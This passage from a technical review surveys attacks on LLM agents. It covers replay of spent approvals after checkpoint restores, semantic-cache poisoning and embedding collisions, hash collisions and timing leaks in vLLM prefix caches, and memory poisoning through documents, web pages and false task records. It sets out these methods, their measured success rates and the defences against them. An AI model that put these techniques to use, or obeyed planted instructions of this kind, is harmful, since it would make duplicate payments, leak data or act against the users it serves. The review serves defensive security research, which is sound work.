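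Xu and colleagues express the guarantee as a chain of limits on how many uses the ledger issues, how many it admits for execution and how many take effect in the outside world:

N(effect) ≤ N(admit) ≤ N(issue) ≤ b.

The ledger alone can enforce the two inequalities on the right. The one on the left also requires the outside service to recognise the idempotency key. If a bank ignores these keys, a retry after a lost reply can still pay twice. Xu and colleagues observed such duplicates when they tested a service of this kind.

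### How often agents ask again

Xu and colleagues measured how often agents repeat requests when the outcome of an action is uncertain. They tested agents from three model families on 282 high-risk actions and four types of failure, running each combination three times, for a total of 10,152 recorded runs. The agents made 4,036 equivalent repeat requests, a rate of 39.8%.

| What went wrong | Rate of equivalent repeat requests |
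|---|---|
| The acknowledgement got lost | 58% |
| The call timed out | 46% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31% |
| The agent delegated the task or restarted | 24% |

The rates for the three model families ranged from 36% to 44%. Asking again after a timeout is often sensible, and these agents did so without any prompting from an attacker. An attacker who can delay or drop replies could cause the same timeouts deliberately.

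An issuer that tracked only token identifiers rejected every attempt to reuse an old token, but issued a new one for each of the 4,036 repeat requests. That result follows from the issuer's design. The 39.8% figure is more useful because it shows how often agents would run into the problem when an outcome is uncertain.

Systems that check whether an action is allowed don't stop it from being repeated. In 282 matched workflows, three such systems (Progent, PACT and AIRGuard) let through between 1% and 11% of unauthorised first actions, but allowed every repeat under a new token. A fourth system, SUDP, ties a single-use grant to one exact operation. It blocked every attempt to reuse a grant, but still allowed a new grant for the same confirmation.

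CapLease prevented all the repeats, and so did a plain server ledger that Xu and colleagues built for comparison, with the same records and state changes. The difference is that CapLease gives the executing program an authenticated statement of what the user authorised, whereas the ledger gives it a reference to look up on the server. The protection comes from the stored record, so a developer with one central server gains no extra replay protection from a signed token. The token may still be convenient in a system whose parts run separately, because each part can read what the authorisation covers.

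Both versions also passed tests with simultaneous requests, stolen tokens and repeated confirmation events. In 12,000 runs with deliberate crashes and restarts, Xu and colleagues found no excess use when the outside service recognised the key. The protocol's steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

### What the ledger takes on trust

A ledger has to match equivalent requests even when they are written differently, because agents rarely repeat a request word for word. One request may give the amount as "500" and the next as "500.00", or use a different name for the same account. CapLease uses rules for each tool to convert requests into a standard form. In a test with 324 pairs of equivalent calls, these rules reduced the share of pairs that went unmatched from 13.9% to 0.9%. None of 324 pairs with different effects were wrongly matched. Someone has to write these rules for every high-risk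 tool, and CapLease rejects requests that it can't interpret clearly.

Wrong information about a tool or a source is a more serious problem. Xu and colleagues repeated 9,584 security cases with deliberate errors in the information the system trusts. With correct information, none ended in an unsafe action. When they marked tools that change data as read-only, 97% of cases did. When they gave outside material the same authority as the user's own words, 94% did. The ledger still correctly counted each use of a permission, but the user had never given those permissions.

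Blocking an action can also leave a task unfinished. Of 100 tasks under attack, agents safely completed 9 when the system simply refused the bad request, 37 when the refusal came with structured feedback, and 55 when it came with guidance on planning around the reason for the refusal.

### Restored checkpoints

Many agent frameworks let users return to an earlier checkpoint to recover from an error or try another approach. The framework can restore the conversation and perhaps the files, but it can't take back a payment or an email. Once restored, the agent has no memory of what it did after the checkpoint.

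*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this defeats ordinary idempotency keys. An agent transfers $500 to Bob and makes up a unique reference for the payment. It then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, whose faulty reply makes the agent crash. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent pays again with a newly made-up reference. The bank therefore treats the payment as a new transaction, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

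A conventional program would repeat its request exactly, with the same idempotency key, if its developers had saved the key, but a language model writes the request again from scratch. Even at temperature zero, which is supposed to make the model always choose the most likely token, the text can differ because rounding on the graphics processors can vary between runs. The key therefore has to come from outside the model, as in CapLease, where the ledger computes it from a stored record.

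Zheng and colleagues call this attack Action Replay. They tested it using Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. It produced a duplicate payment in all ten trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the ten trials without one. The results show that the attack works in this setup, but they are weak evidence about other models or real banks, some of which have further checks for duplicate payments.

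A second attack, Authority Resurrection, reuses a spent approval. A customer, Alice, makes a legitimate request for her data to be deleted, and an employee asks an agent to delete it. A manager approves, and the agent receives a single-use token and deletes the data. The employee then restores the agent to its state just after the approval. The agent has the token again, with no record of having used it, and the employee tells it to delete Bob's data instead.

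A server that checks only the token's signature accepts a reused token, as happened in both trials that Zheng and colleagues ran. A server that kept a record of spent tokens rejected every attempt. The example has another flaw, because the manager had approved a deletion for Alice but the token worked for Bob. A token whose signature covered the customer's name would have failed for Bob even without a record of spent tokens. The server still needs that record to stop the agent from repeating an action on the same target.

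CapLease's guarantee assumes that nobody rolls back the ledger. An operator who restores the ledger from last night's backup could reactivate every authorisation that agents have used since then. Zheng and colleagues cite a reported fault of this kind in HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and other secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after an administrator restored the database from a snapshot.

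Duplicate actions after a restart are a familiar complaint. Zheng and colleagues collected problem reports for 12 agent frameworks and found cases where tools ran twice after a resume, emails went out again and charges were repeated. None of the frameworks guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. Most of the reports come from users, so they show that the problem is widespread but not how often it occurs. *Resume Means Resume* (2026), a formal specification of how agents should resume, describes *ACRFence* as establishing the threat with a proof of concept and a survey of issues.

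*ACRFence* proposes a defence of the same name, a proxy that records every irreversible tool call. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the record. If a new call has the same purpose as a recorded one and differs only in details such as the reference number, the proxy returns the old result without repeating the action. If the recipient or the amount has changed, it blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. The proxy also warns an agent that tries to use a spent credential.

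This would spare developers from writing rules for every tool, which CapLease requires. But the comparison would depend on a language model that can make mistakes and that an attacker might deceive. Zheng and colleagues have not yet implemented the defence, so there is no evidence on how often it would misjudge a call.

### A valid check on the wrong files

A payment ledger protects against only some of the problems a restore can cause. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in which a framework restores some parts of an agent's state and leaves others unchanged. Each part may be genuine and correctly restored, but the agent can still resume in a combination of states that never existed before the restore.

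In one attack, a coding agent removes malicious code from a project and runs a security check, which the cleaned project passes. After a later failure, the user restores the earlier files. The agent keeps the result of the check, treats the project as safe and releases it with the malicious code. To prevent this, the result would have to include a hash of the files it covered, and the agent's software would have to compare that hash with the files just before the release. A signature on the result alone would not prevent the attack.

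Wu and colleagues demonstrated attacks on three systems, including a duplicate payment under one approval in LangGraph. They tested five systems in 1,735 task runs and found that such failures were common, although the pattern depended on which parts each system restored. Some failures involve chance. For example, if a release depends on a randomly chosen set of tests, an attacker who can cause repeated restores gets more chances to have a faulty version pass.

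Sometimes the missing information is outside the agent's computer. In another attack, a user had authorised a forwarding rule for a test mailbox, but the mail service applied each rule to whichever mailbox was active at the time. After a restore, the agent repeated the request while the user's real mailbox was active, and the service began to forward real emails. A hash of the agent's files would not have revealed that the active mailbox had changed. To prevent the attack, the request would have had to name the test mailbox, so that the service could reject it or apply it to the right mailbox.

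## Cached answers served to the wrong question

A semantic cache reuses old answers by design, usually from other users' questions, whereas a queue or a checkpoint delivers an old result to the wrong task only when something goes wrong. Reusing answers saves money because many people ask a shop or a search service nearly the same questions, but it also lets one user influence the answers others receive.

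### From question to stored answer

The cache first passes a question to an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It then looks for the stored question with the closest vector. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which equals 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. If the best match reaches a threshold τ, the cache returns the answer stored with it. Otherwise the language model answers, and the cache stores the new question and answer.

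Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show how a match can go wrong. Suppose the three numbers roughly represent cancellation, delivery and timing, and the last is positive for "after" and negative for "before". The cache holds one question, "Can I cancel after my order ships?", with the vector (5, 5, 1).

| New question | Vector | Similarity to the stored question |
|---|---|---|
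| "Can I cancel before my order ships?" | (5, 5, −1) | 49/51 ≈ 0.96 |
| "Where is my parcel?" | (0, 5, 0) | 25/(5√51) ≈ 0.70 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the cache correctly leaves the parcel question to the model. But the customer who asks about cancelling before shipping gets the cached answer about cancelling after shipping, which is that she can't. A threshold of 0.97 would separate the two questions but also reject many useful matches. *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 questions with paraphrases of them, and one pair in twenty scored below 0.86 with the paper's main embedding model.

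GPTCache, a widely used open-source semantic cache, selects five candidates by their vectors, then uses a second model to score them more carefully. *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives its default similarity threshold as 0.8, and lists the same value for Microsoft's Azure and 0.75 for Amazon's AWS.

### Collisions on purpose

An attacker can also create a false match deliberately. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain how this is possible in *From Similarity to Vulnerability* by treating the embedding as a fuzzy hash. Changing one letter of the input to a cryptographic hash function changes the whole output unpredictably, so nobody can work towards a chosen output step by step. But a cache that matches embeddings is useful only if small changes in wording leave the vector almost unchanged, which lets an attacker alter a text little by little and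 measure after each change whether its vector has moved closer to the target.

Zhang and colleagues also derive a lower bound on wrong matches. If the cache serves a particular stored answer to a share h of all questions, and the answer is right for a share g, then

P(wrong | hit) ≥ 1 − g/h.

For example, if the cache serves an answer to 6% of all questions but the answer suits only 4.5% of all questions, at least a quarter of the hits are wrong. This counting argument gives no information about a cache that serves the answer to fewer questions than it suits. The claim that semantic caches are inherently vulnerable depends more on the experiments.

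In the key-collision attack, the attacker writes a malicious prompt and adds a suffix. A search program changes the suffix until the whole prompt's vector is close to that of a question the victim is likely to ask. The model follows the malicious part, and the cache stores its response under a vector that the victim's question will match.

The attacker needs an ordinary account on a service that shares its cache between users, and has to predict a question another user will ask. They don't need write access to the cache. They also don't need to know its embedding model or threshold, because they can use a public embedding model to search for a prompt that the cache would match to that question.

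Finding out whether a suffix works is harder. The attacker can plant the prompt, send the victim's question and measure the response time, since a cache hit is much faster than a new answer. But if the test fails, the model answers the victim's question and the cache stores that answer. Every later test will then return the stored answer, because the question matches exactly. The attacker can't delete it and has to wait until it expires. CacheAttack-1, the first version of the attack, incurs this delay for every candidate. CacheAttack-2 tries the candidates on a local imitation of the cache and tests only the promising ones on the real service.

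Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on GPTCache with the model Qwen3-8B and 50 ordinary questions. With CacheAttack-2, 83% of the questions hit the planted entry and 77% returned malicious content. For CacheAttack-1, the figures were 87% and 81%. On the AWS and Azure caches, CacheAttack-2 had hit rates of 78% and 87%. Hit rates ranged from 50% to 87% when the stand-in embedding model differed from the cache's, and exceeded 92% when the two were the same. The experiments don't appear to include competing entries from other users, which would make the attack harder.

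The consequences are worse for agents whose caches store tool calls and their results. In a test based on a public set of tool-use tasks, the attack reduced the share of correct tool choices from 93% to 9% and the share of correct answers from 87% to 3%. (The paper's formulas define the figures under attack differently, but only this reading fits the drops it reports.) Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated the attack on a financial agent. The attacker planted an answer containing an order to sell 5,000 shares. A victim who asked about market news received that answer, and the agent then sold the victim's shares.

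A signature on the answer alone would not have helped, because the answer was genuine. A signature that also covers the request, as in sign-c, would show that the answer belongs to another question. But it would also flag every legitimate hit on a reworded question, so a semantic cache can't use this check unless its operator re-signs each reused answer. The new signature would then show only that the cache had found a match.

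### Poisoning with the victim's own question

In semantic cache poisoning, which Wu, Wang and colleagues describe, the attacker copies the target question and adds text that makes the model give the desired answer. The attacker does not need to search for a suffix. In one of their examples, the attacker asks for the best virtual-reality headset and adds invented news about the success of an obscure brand. The model recommends that brand, and the cache stores the recommendation. Because most of the attacker's text is the original question, the vectors of the two prompts are close enough that later users who ask only the question receive the same recommendation.

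The added text can be a plain request, false background information or an injected command to ignore the question. Wu, Wang and colleagues made 500 attempts in each setting, with 1,000 other questions in the cache. Without knowing the embedding model, they succeeded in 76% to 93% of attempts on the caches of AWS, Azure and Alibaba, and in 78% to 94% on GPTCache. On GPTCache, about 96% of reworded versions of the target questions also returned the planted answer.

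Honest entries already in the cache can block this attack. If one answers a very similar question, the cache may return that answer to the attacker without storing a new one, or return it to the victim instead of the planted answer. The attacker can wait for the honest entry to expire or send enough unrelated questions to push it out. GPTCache holds 1,000 entries by default and removes the oldest first. The planted entry also expires or gets pushed out, so the attacker has to keep sending it.

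Retrieval can make false matches more likely. *Cache Me, Catch You* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) simulated a customer-service system that embeds each question together with the documents it has retrieved. Different questions often bring up the same documents, and the mean similarity to the malicious questions rose from about 0.77 to 0.83. With retrieval, the attackers needed 100 planted entries to reach the success rate that took 500 without it.

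Filters that examine only the attacker's prompt often miss the attack because a request to introduce a brand looks harmless. Wu, Wang and colleagues instead check whether the stored answer fits the new question. They measure the answer's perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns it a low probability given the question. For example, an answer about Mount Fuji has high perplexity after a question about the world's highest mountain. They acknowledge that the check may miss answers such as an advertisement for an obscure headset, which does not have high perplexity after a question about headsets.

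### Checking the start of the answer

LaCache, which Liang and colleagues propose, also checks the stored answer, but compares it with the start of a new one. When a question matches a stored question, a small model generates the first 20 tokens of a new answer, and LaCache compares their embedding with that of the stored answer's first 20 tokens. If the embeddings are similar enough, LaCache returns the stored answer. Otherwise, the main model answers the question, reusing as many of the 20 new tokens as it accepts. The idea is that attackers can shape their own prompts but can't control how the model begins to answer the victim's question.

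The table shows how often a planted answer reached the victim in tests with Qwen3.6-35B. The attackers had optimised all the prompts against the cache's embedding model.

| Defence | Key collision | Poisoning, plain request | Poisoning, injected command | Poisoning, false background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 91% | 95% | 97% |
| Perplexity of the prompt | 65% | 87% | 93% | 97% |
| Perplexity of question and answer | 52% | 58% | 72% | 41% |
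| Language model as judge | 1% | 47% | 44% | 87% |
| LaCache | 0% | 4% | 1% | 14% |

These percentages count only prompts that made the model produce the intended answer. For false background, 112 of 500 prompts did so, so the attack's overall success rate without a defence was about 22%.

With LaCache, 93% of the honest paraphrases still hit the cache. The extra check took 69 milliseconds, or 50 with a smaller draft model. Liang and colleagues estimate that LaCache keeps 73% to 97% of the computing savings of an unprotected cache.

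Liang and colleagues also prove that LaCache detects an attack with high probability, but they assume that the malicious answer is far from the honest one in the embedding and that this difference shows in the first 20 tokens. A false answer can be much closer than that. In their examples, the statement that Sydney is the capital of Australia has a similarity of 0.82 to the start of the correct answer, and the statement that water boils at 80 degrees Celsius at sea level scores 0.83. They present these examples to show that correct answers score higher, at 0.97 and 0.95. But the threshold for this combination of models is 0.70, so by these figures LaCache would return both false answers. A threshold above 0.83 would stop them but would also reject more than a tenth of the honest matches.

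An attacker can also put the malicious content later in the answer. Liang and colleagues tested prompts that ask for a normal answer of about 40 words, followed by a false statement. The attack succeeded in 17% of 200 attempts. They think readers would find the results implausible, because the false statement often contradicts the answer before it. That is a fair point about their examples, but an advertisement or a harmful link could follow a correct answer without contradicting it. An agent may also execute a tool call at the end of an answer even if the call does not fit the text.

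### Restricting what users share

A separate cache for each user stops one user from planting answers for another. Wu, Wang and colleagues point out that it also removes most of the benefit, since one person seldom asks the same thing twice. A cache for each company would keep more of the benefit, but an attacker with an account there could still poison it. Separate caches also don't help if the victim's own agent reads a malicious document and stores an answer based on it.

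Exact matching defeats both attacks because the attacker's additions change the question. This works only if the cache compares everything that affected the answer, including the system prompt, the conversation history and the retrieved documents. If it compares only the last message, an attacker can put the malicious instruction earlier in the conversation and end with the victim's exact question. Exact matching also misses every paraphrase, which is why operators choose semantic caches.

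Expiry limits how long a planted answer stays in the cache. Alibaba's default in the tests was ten seconds, but the attack still worked because the attacker could resend the prompt. A short lifetime is more useful against answers that were correct when cached but have since become wrong, such as last week's stock level. None of the similarity checks would reliably detect these, since an outdated answer can closely resemble the current one.

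Another rule would be to cache no answers that drew on untrusted text. This would keep out answers based on web pages and emails. In both attacks, however, the untrusted text is the user's own prompt, and a rule that also excluded answers to user prompts would leave almost nothing to share. An operator could still fill a shared cache with its own questions and approved answers, and give users no way to add entries. Customers would get fast answers to common questions, but the cache could still match a question containing "before" to one containing "after".

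Adding a secret string to every text before embedding it lowered the attack's hit rate on GPTCache by at most 21 percentage points in tests by Zhang and colleagues. The secret probably moves the attacker's text and the victim's question in much the same direction, so the two stay close together. A secret is much more effective in a cryptographic hash, where it changes every output unpredictably.

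### Prefix caches and weak hashes

With a prefix cache, the model reuses stored computations only when a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one. It still processes the rest of the prompt and generates a new answer. If the matching is correct, an attacker can add entries to the cache but can't change anyone else's answer, because the stored computations are the ones the model would have produced without the cache.

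Many systems compare hashes instead of the text. vLLM, a popular program for running language models, divides a prompt into blocks of 16 tokens by default and computes a key for each block from its tokens and the previous block's key. Wu, Ying and colleagues tested version 0.6.4, which computed these keys with Python's built-in hash function. That function is fast but offers no protection against deliberate collisions, and they found two different blocks with the same key in about 30 minutes on two processor cores, at a cost of around five cents.

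With such a collision, an attacker can make the model use computations for one text when it is supposed to be processing another. In one experiment, Wu, Ying and colleagues used a collision to replace part of a system prompt. They copied the published structure of the prompt for xAI's chatbot Grok, but ran the test on their own vLLM server with an open model. Because the prompt contains the date, one of its blocks changes every day. An attacker who submits a colliding block just before midnight can get it into the cache before honest requests add the real one. In another experiment, a code-review system missed a malicious import because the block containing it had the same key as an earlier, harmless block.

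A signature on the prompt would not reveal that the model is using cached computations from different text, because the prompt is intact and its signature is valid. The check has to take place in the cache.

This weakness is easier to fix than the one in a semantic cache, because a prefix cache doesn't need similar texts to have similar keys. A secret random starting value prevents attackers from calculating collisions in advance, and Wu, Ying and colleagues estimate that it raises the cost of an attack to about $88 million. The cryptographic hash function SHA-256 makes collisions infeasible to find, but adds 100 to 200 nanoseconds per token. vLLM added both as options after the researchers' report.

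vLLM hashed an image's pixels without its dimensions, so a picture of a dog and a distorted, unrecognisable version of it had the same cache key. After the moderation system had accepted the distorted version, it accepted the original too. A better hash function would not have fixed this, because the dimensions were missing from its input. vLLM now includes them.

Some experimental systems look up stored computations by similarity instead of exact text, so they lose the protection of an ordinary prefix cache. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, CacheAttack-2 hit these systems in 80% of cases.

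### What response times reveal

Even a correct prefix cache can leak information if customers share it. *Cache Sharing in LLM serving system*, a page accompanying research on these leaks, explains that the stored computations for a token depend only on the tokens before it. Requests with the same opening can therefore share them, and the page notes that this affects the time until the first token of the answer. An attacker can send a guess at someone else's prompt and measure that time. A fast response suggests that another customer recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

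The attacker can reconstruct longer text by extending a correct guess piece by piece. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) describes such attacks on confidential system prompts and other users' prompts. tianpan.co's *Prompt Cache as Covert Channel* (2026) reports 92.3% accuracy with an average of 234 requests per token, but the post seems to combine results from separate studies, so the figures are uncertain. The method works best on predictable text, such as a standard form with one unknown entry, because a wrong guess near the beginning prevents any later match.

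A semantic cache reveals less about the exact wording of an earlier question, because any sufficiently similar question gets a fast response. But it also returns the stored answer, which may contain another customer's personal details.

Stronger hash functions don't prevent timing leaks, because a correct guess still matches the cached entry. Including a customer identifier in the key prevents timing leaks between customers and stops customers from planting entries for each other, but the operator then has to repeat computations for text that many customers have in common. The operator could share cache entries for a public system prompt and keep everything after it separate. Sharing entries for a confidential system prompt, however, would again let outsiders test their guesses.

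## How malicious text enters agent memory and returns

An answer planted in a semantic cache goes directly to the next person who asks a similar question. Text planted in a retrieval store or in agent memory first enters a prompt, where the model may follow it or ignore it. This attack is less certain to work but has a wider reach, because the planted text can influence any later task for which the pipeline retrieves it, including tasks in which the agent sends emails or runs code.

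### Poisoned retrieval stores

A retrieval store is the simpler case. Many stores take in text from people the operator doesn't control, such as web pages or a wiki that thousands of employees can edit. To change the answer to a particular question, an attacker writes a document that resembles the question closely enough for the search to select it. The document must also lead the model to the attacker's answer once it is in the prompt.

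Early research, reviewed by Srivastava and He (2025) in *MemoryGraft*, showed that very few documents can be enough for an attack. PoisonedRAG, from 2024, treated the choice of wording as an optimisation problem and reached success rates of almost 90% with a handful of texts. Phantom needed a single document, which the search returned when a question contained a certain trigger phrase. CorruptRAG needed only one document and no trigger, and another attack used a "blocker" document to make the model refuse particular questions. The success rates come from older models and are mostly of historical interest.

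In a retrieval store, the malicious text stays as the attacker wrote it, and the operator can keep a record of its author and address. Agent memory is harder to check because the agent writes the entry itself, often in its own words, so the entry looks like the agent's own knowledge. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) find that current systems have no robust way to track where such an entry came from.

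*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory may leak one invoice if it believes the email, but an agent with memory may save the claim as a user preference and forward every later invoice, long after the email has left the prompt.

### Writing, retrieval and use

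To succeed, a planted memory has to pass three stages. The agent must write it to memory, the pipeline must retrieve it in a later session, and the model must act on it. The overall success rate is the product

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(used | retrieved),

where the vertical bar means "given that". Each rate counts only the cases that passed the stage before.

Figures from Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, show how much this matters. In one of their settings, the assistant ran on GPT-5.5 and a separate program, the memory manager, decided what to save. Malicious documents tried to plant false memories that would later lead the assistant to take a harmful action. The manager saved 46.5% of them. When the user later asked for something on a related topic, the pipeline retrieved 96% of the planted memories, and the assistant acted on 79%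 of those it received:

0.465 × 0.96 × 0.79 ≈ 0.35.

Multiplying the three rates suggests that the attack would succeed in about a third of cases, although two of the rates are much higher. For requests on unrelated topics, the retrieval and use rates were both 13%, so the product falls to about 0.8%. These products are estimates, because Pulipaka and colleagues measured the stages separately and placed memories directly in the store for the later stages. Their end-to-end figures for related requests range across models from 3% to 66% for harmful actions and from 41% to 74% for changes in conversational behaviour.

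Published success rates are hard to compare because some studies count a success when the agent saves the malicious text, others when a search returns it, and others when the agent does what the attacker wanted.

The formula also covers only one pass. An agent that acts on a planted memory may record what it did, creating a new entry with the same malicious content. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish persistence, in which the original entry returns, from propagation, in which later entries repeat its content. They built a benchmark of 155 task sequences, with up to 60 tasks each, to trace both. All five memory systems they tested were vulnerable, and tuning the malicious text to a particular system raised attack success by roughly 2% to 31%.

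### Four ways into memory

Dash and colleagues identify four write channels, which differ in what starts the write and in what determines the content.

| Write channel | What starts the write | What determines the content | How an attacker can exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A request to remember something | The request | Put such a request in a document, where the model may take it for the user's |
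| Standing rule in the system prompt | Any content that seems to fit the rule | The model's judgement | State a false fact that looks worth keeping |
| Compaction, which condenses a long history | The prompt reaches a length limit, or the session ends | The model's summary | Repeat a claim until it seems important |
| Experience turned into a procedure | The agent completes a new kind of task or recovers from an error | The model's judgement | Get a harmful step into the task, so that the agent saves it as part of a working method |

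They trace the danger to nine structural weaknesses. Two are limits of the model, which can't reliably separate instructions from data or tell which source a statement in a long prompt came from. Two more are in the developer's prompts. A rule to save anything "relevant or important" sets no clear limit on what the model should save, and compaction prompts usually don't ask it to treat outside text differently from the user's own words.

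The other five concern the surrounding software. Most importantly, the software typically saves whatever the model decides to save, without checking it first. All sources share one prompt, so any of them can influence that decision. An attacker can also choose when compaction happens by making a document long enough to reach the limit while the malicious text is still in the prompt.

Agents that write their own procedures, often called skills, save each new skill without review. Some later revise the skill based on experience, and treat every step that ran without an error as confirmed. If a harmful step runs without an error, later versions of the skill may depend on its output, which makes the step harder to remove.

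### What MPBench measured

Dash and colleagues tested these channels with MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases. They ran it on OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, two open-source assistants with long-term memory, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. In each case, the agent first does an ordinary task with material that contains the malicious text. A second language model then checks whether the agent's memory contains the attacker's instruction, in any wording. If it does, the agent gets a request on a related topic in a new session, and the second model checks whether the response reflects the instruction.

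The second rate therefore combines retrieval and use. In the table, the "overall" columns multiply the two published rates.

| Attack | OpenClaw: written | Used if written | Overall | Hermes: written | Used if written | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction to remember | 18% | 44% | 8% | 43% | 86% | 37% |
| Instruction that waits for the user to say "yes" | 68% | 14% | 9% | 76% | 93% | 70% |
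| Repeated claim that enters a summary | 45% | 11% | 5% | 85% | 70% | 59% |
| False fact in a plausible document | 8% | 6% | 0.5% | 65% | 42% | 27% |
| False record of a successful task | 32% | 12% | 4% | 73% | 35% | 26% |
| Harmful step in a saved procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58% | 62% | 36% |

Hermes was easier to poison than OpenClaw with every attack that worked on both. Its rules for saving are broader, and it compacts its memory at 2,200 characters, which outside text can easily reach. It also places its saved memory in the system prompt at the start of each session, so a planted entry is present whatever the user asks. OpenClaw wrote 68% of the "yes" instructions to memory but later followed only 14% of those, probably because it loads memories only when the agent searches for them.

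Dash and colleagues conclude that agents which write and retrieve memories more readily are easier to poison, but also that this readiness makes them useful for long projects. The mechanism is convincing, but the evidence is a comparison of two agents with a single model. In the email, Slack and web cases, the malicious text also arrived in a block labelled as outside data rather than through a real tool call, so poisoning rates in actual use could differ.

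Filters for prompt injection detected some attacks much more easily than others. The best of four, PromptArmor, which uses a language model with 70 billion parameters, flagged 84% of the attacks that contained a recognisable instruction or pattern, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or task records. It raised false alarms on 1% of harmless text. Retraining or adapting the filters on memory poisoning examples improved detection only modestly, if at all. A false statement about company policy need not contain anything suspicious, and the agent saves it because it seems useful.

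### From database access to ordinary questions

The first attacks on agent memory assumed a powerful attacker. *AgentPoison* (2024) describes how to find a trigger, a short phrase that changes how the search handles any question containing it. An optimisation program adjusts the phrase until the vectors of all such questions fall into a small region of their own, where the attacker's records also lie. The search then retrieves those records for questions containing the trigger and the usual entries for all others. The attack doesn't require training the model, and its developers tested it on three agents.

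AgentPoison requires the attacker to have write access to the memory database, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MemPoison*. Someone also has to put the trigger into a question. Anyone with write access could do plenty of other damage, so AgentPoison is more useful for testing how search can fail than for showing a likely attack.

In MINJA, an attack that Dong, Xu and colleagues published in 2025, the attacker only needs to ask questions as a normal user of an agent whose memory several users share. Suppose a victim will ask about one product's refund limit, and the attacker wants the agent to apply another product's limit. The attacker asks the victim's question first and adds text that leads the agent through bridging steps, reasoning that connects the question to the wrong limit. The agent stores the question and its reasoning in memory.

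An honest user's question would not contain the added text, so the attacker repeats the process with a shorter version of that text each time, a technique called progressive shortening. Eventually, the memory contains a normal-looking question with the malicious reasoning attached. When the victim asks that question, the agent finds the record and imitates it.

Wang, Yang and colleagues re-tested both attacks on a personal, a medical and a financial agent, each with 2,000 honest memories. When the memory stored every text unchanged, AgentPoison succeeded on 43% to 72% of the test questions and MINJA on 6% to 45%. The researchers adapted AgentPoison to work through conversation and usually planted only one entry, so the results are weak evidence of how well the original versions worked under their own conditions.

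MINJA also lowered the personal agent's accuracy on unrelated questions from 93% to 46%, because the search often returned the planted entry instead of a legitimate one. Users would probably notice so many wrong answers.

### False records of success

MemoryGraft, from December 2025, exploits agents that learn from examples. Such an agent saves a record of each task it completes successfully and consults similar records before starting a new task. The attacker supplies false records that describe a harmful shortcut, such as skipping a data check and marking it as passed, as a proven method. The records need no trigger, because a normal request for similar work will retrieve them.

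Srivastava and He tested the attack on Data Interpreter, a data-analysis agent from the MetaGPT framework, with GPT-4o. The attacker adds a file that looks like project documentation and contains a block of code. The agent reads the file and runs the code, which creates a memory store with 100 harmless records and 10 poisoned ones. The harmless records make the store look normal.

The agent searches this store in two ways, by shared words and by similar vectors, and combines the top three results of each search. A poisoned record therefore has to rank highly in only one search. Over 12 test requests, the searches returned 48 records, and 23 of these (47.9%) were poisoned, although poisoned records made up only 9% of the store.

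This figure is a retrieval rate, and the experiment did not measure how often the agent adopted a shortcut after reading about it. The paper's statements about lasting changes in behaviour therefore go beyond its data. Srivastava and He also wrote the test requests by hand, and the requests covered the same field as the poisoned records.

A larger problem is the assumption that the agent runs code from any document it reads. An attacker who can get the agent to run code has little need for false memories, since the code could steal data or change files directly. The result is more relevant to agents that save task records from untrusted material without running anything, as in the false-record attack in MPBench. Hermes saved such records in 73% of cases and later followed 35% of those.

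### Infection through web pages

The attacker in *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) can only publish web pages. In the infection phase, the agent visits a malicious page during a normal task, and its usual memory update saves the page's instructions. In the trigger phase, the agent carries out these instructions while working on other tasks, for example by sending the conversation to the attacker.

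The first type of memory in the study is a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent text:

Mⱼ₊₁ = Truncate(Mⱼ ⊕ Cⱼ, L).

The agent adds each session to its memory and deletes the oldest text when the memory exceeds L tokens, so a planted instruction would normally drop out. The attacker prevents this by including a command to revisit the attacker's page before every action, which adds a fresh copy of the instruction to memory each time. The instruction stayed in memory for more than 20 rounds, while ordinary injections disappeared once the memory had filled up. Because the attack depends on the page remaining available, blocking the page should end the infection once the last copy has left memory.

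In the second type, the agent stores separate entries and retrieves the ones most similar to the current request. When the user books a flight, the agent might never retrieve an instruction it picked up while shopping. The attack therefore surrounds copies of the instruction with sentences about many common subjects, so that almost any request resembles at least one copy. In the test, the attack produced about 240 malicious entries, compared with roughly 100 for ordinary injections. When the agent retrieved 50 entries for an unrelated request, about 23 of them were malicious.

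But the agent had gone through 300 tasks designed to lead it to malicious material, with a memory of 3,000 entries. The experiment shows what happens when an attacker floods a memory, and a single visit to a malicious page would have a much smaller effect. The study also includes qualitative case studies in which a single exposure compromises a medical agent and a shopping agent, but it reports no success rates for them.

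In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, the attack succeeded in about 77% of rounds when the agent stored its raw history. The rate fell to about 12% when the agent stored written reflections on its experience, and to between 3% and 15% when it stored condensed lessons. Yang and colleagues argue that this is no real defence, because even a 15% chance of running an attacker's command is serious. They are right about agents with command-line access, but most of the malicious instructions did not survive the rewriting, so an attacker targeting agents with selective memories needs a different kind of text.

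### A false memory about the user

The sleeper attack in *Hidden in Memory* plants a short false statement about the user in the assistant's memory, such as that they prefer a certain brand or always want exported files uploaded to a certain address. Assistants are supposed to remember statements like these, so the false one looks like the others. It has no effect until the user makes a request to which it seems relevant.

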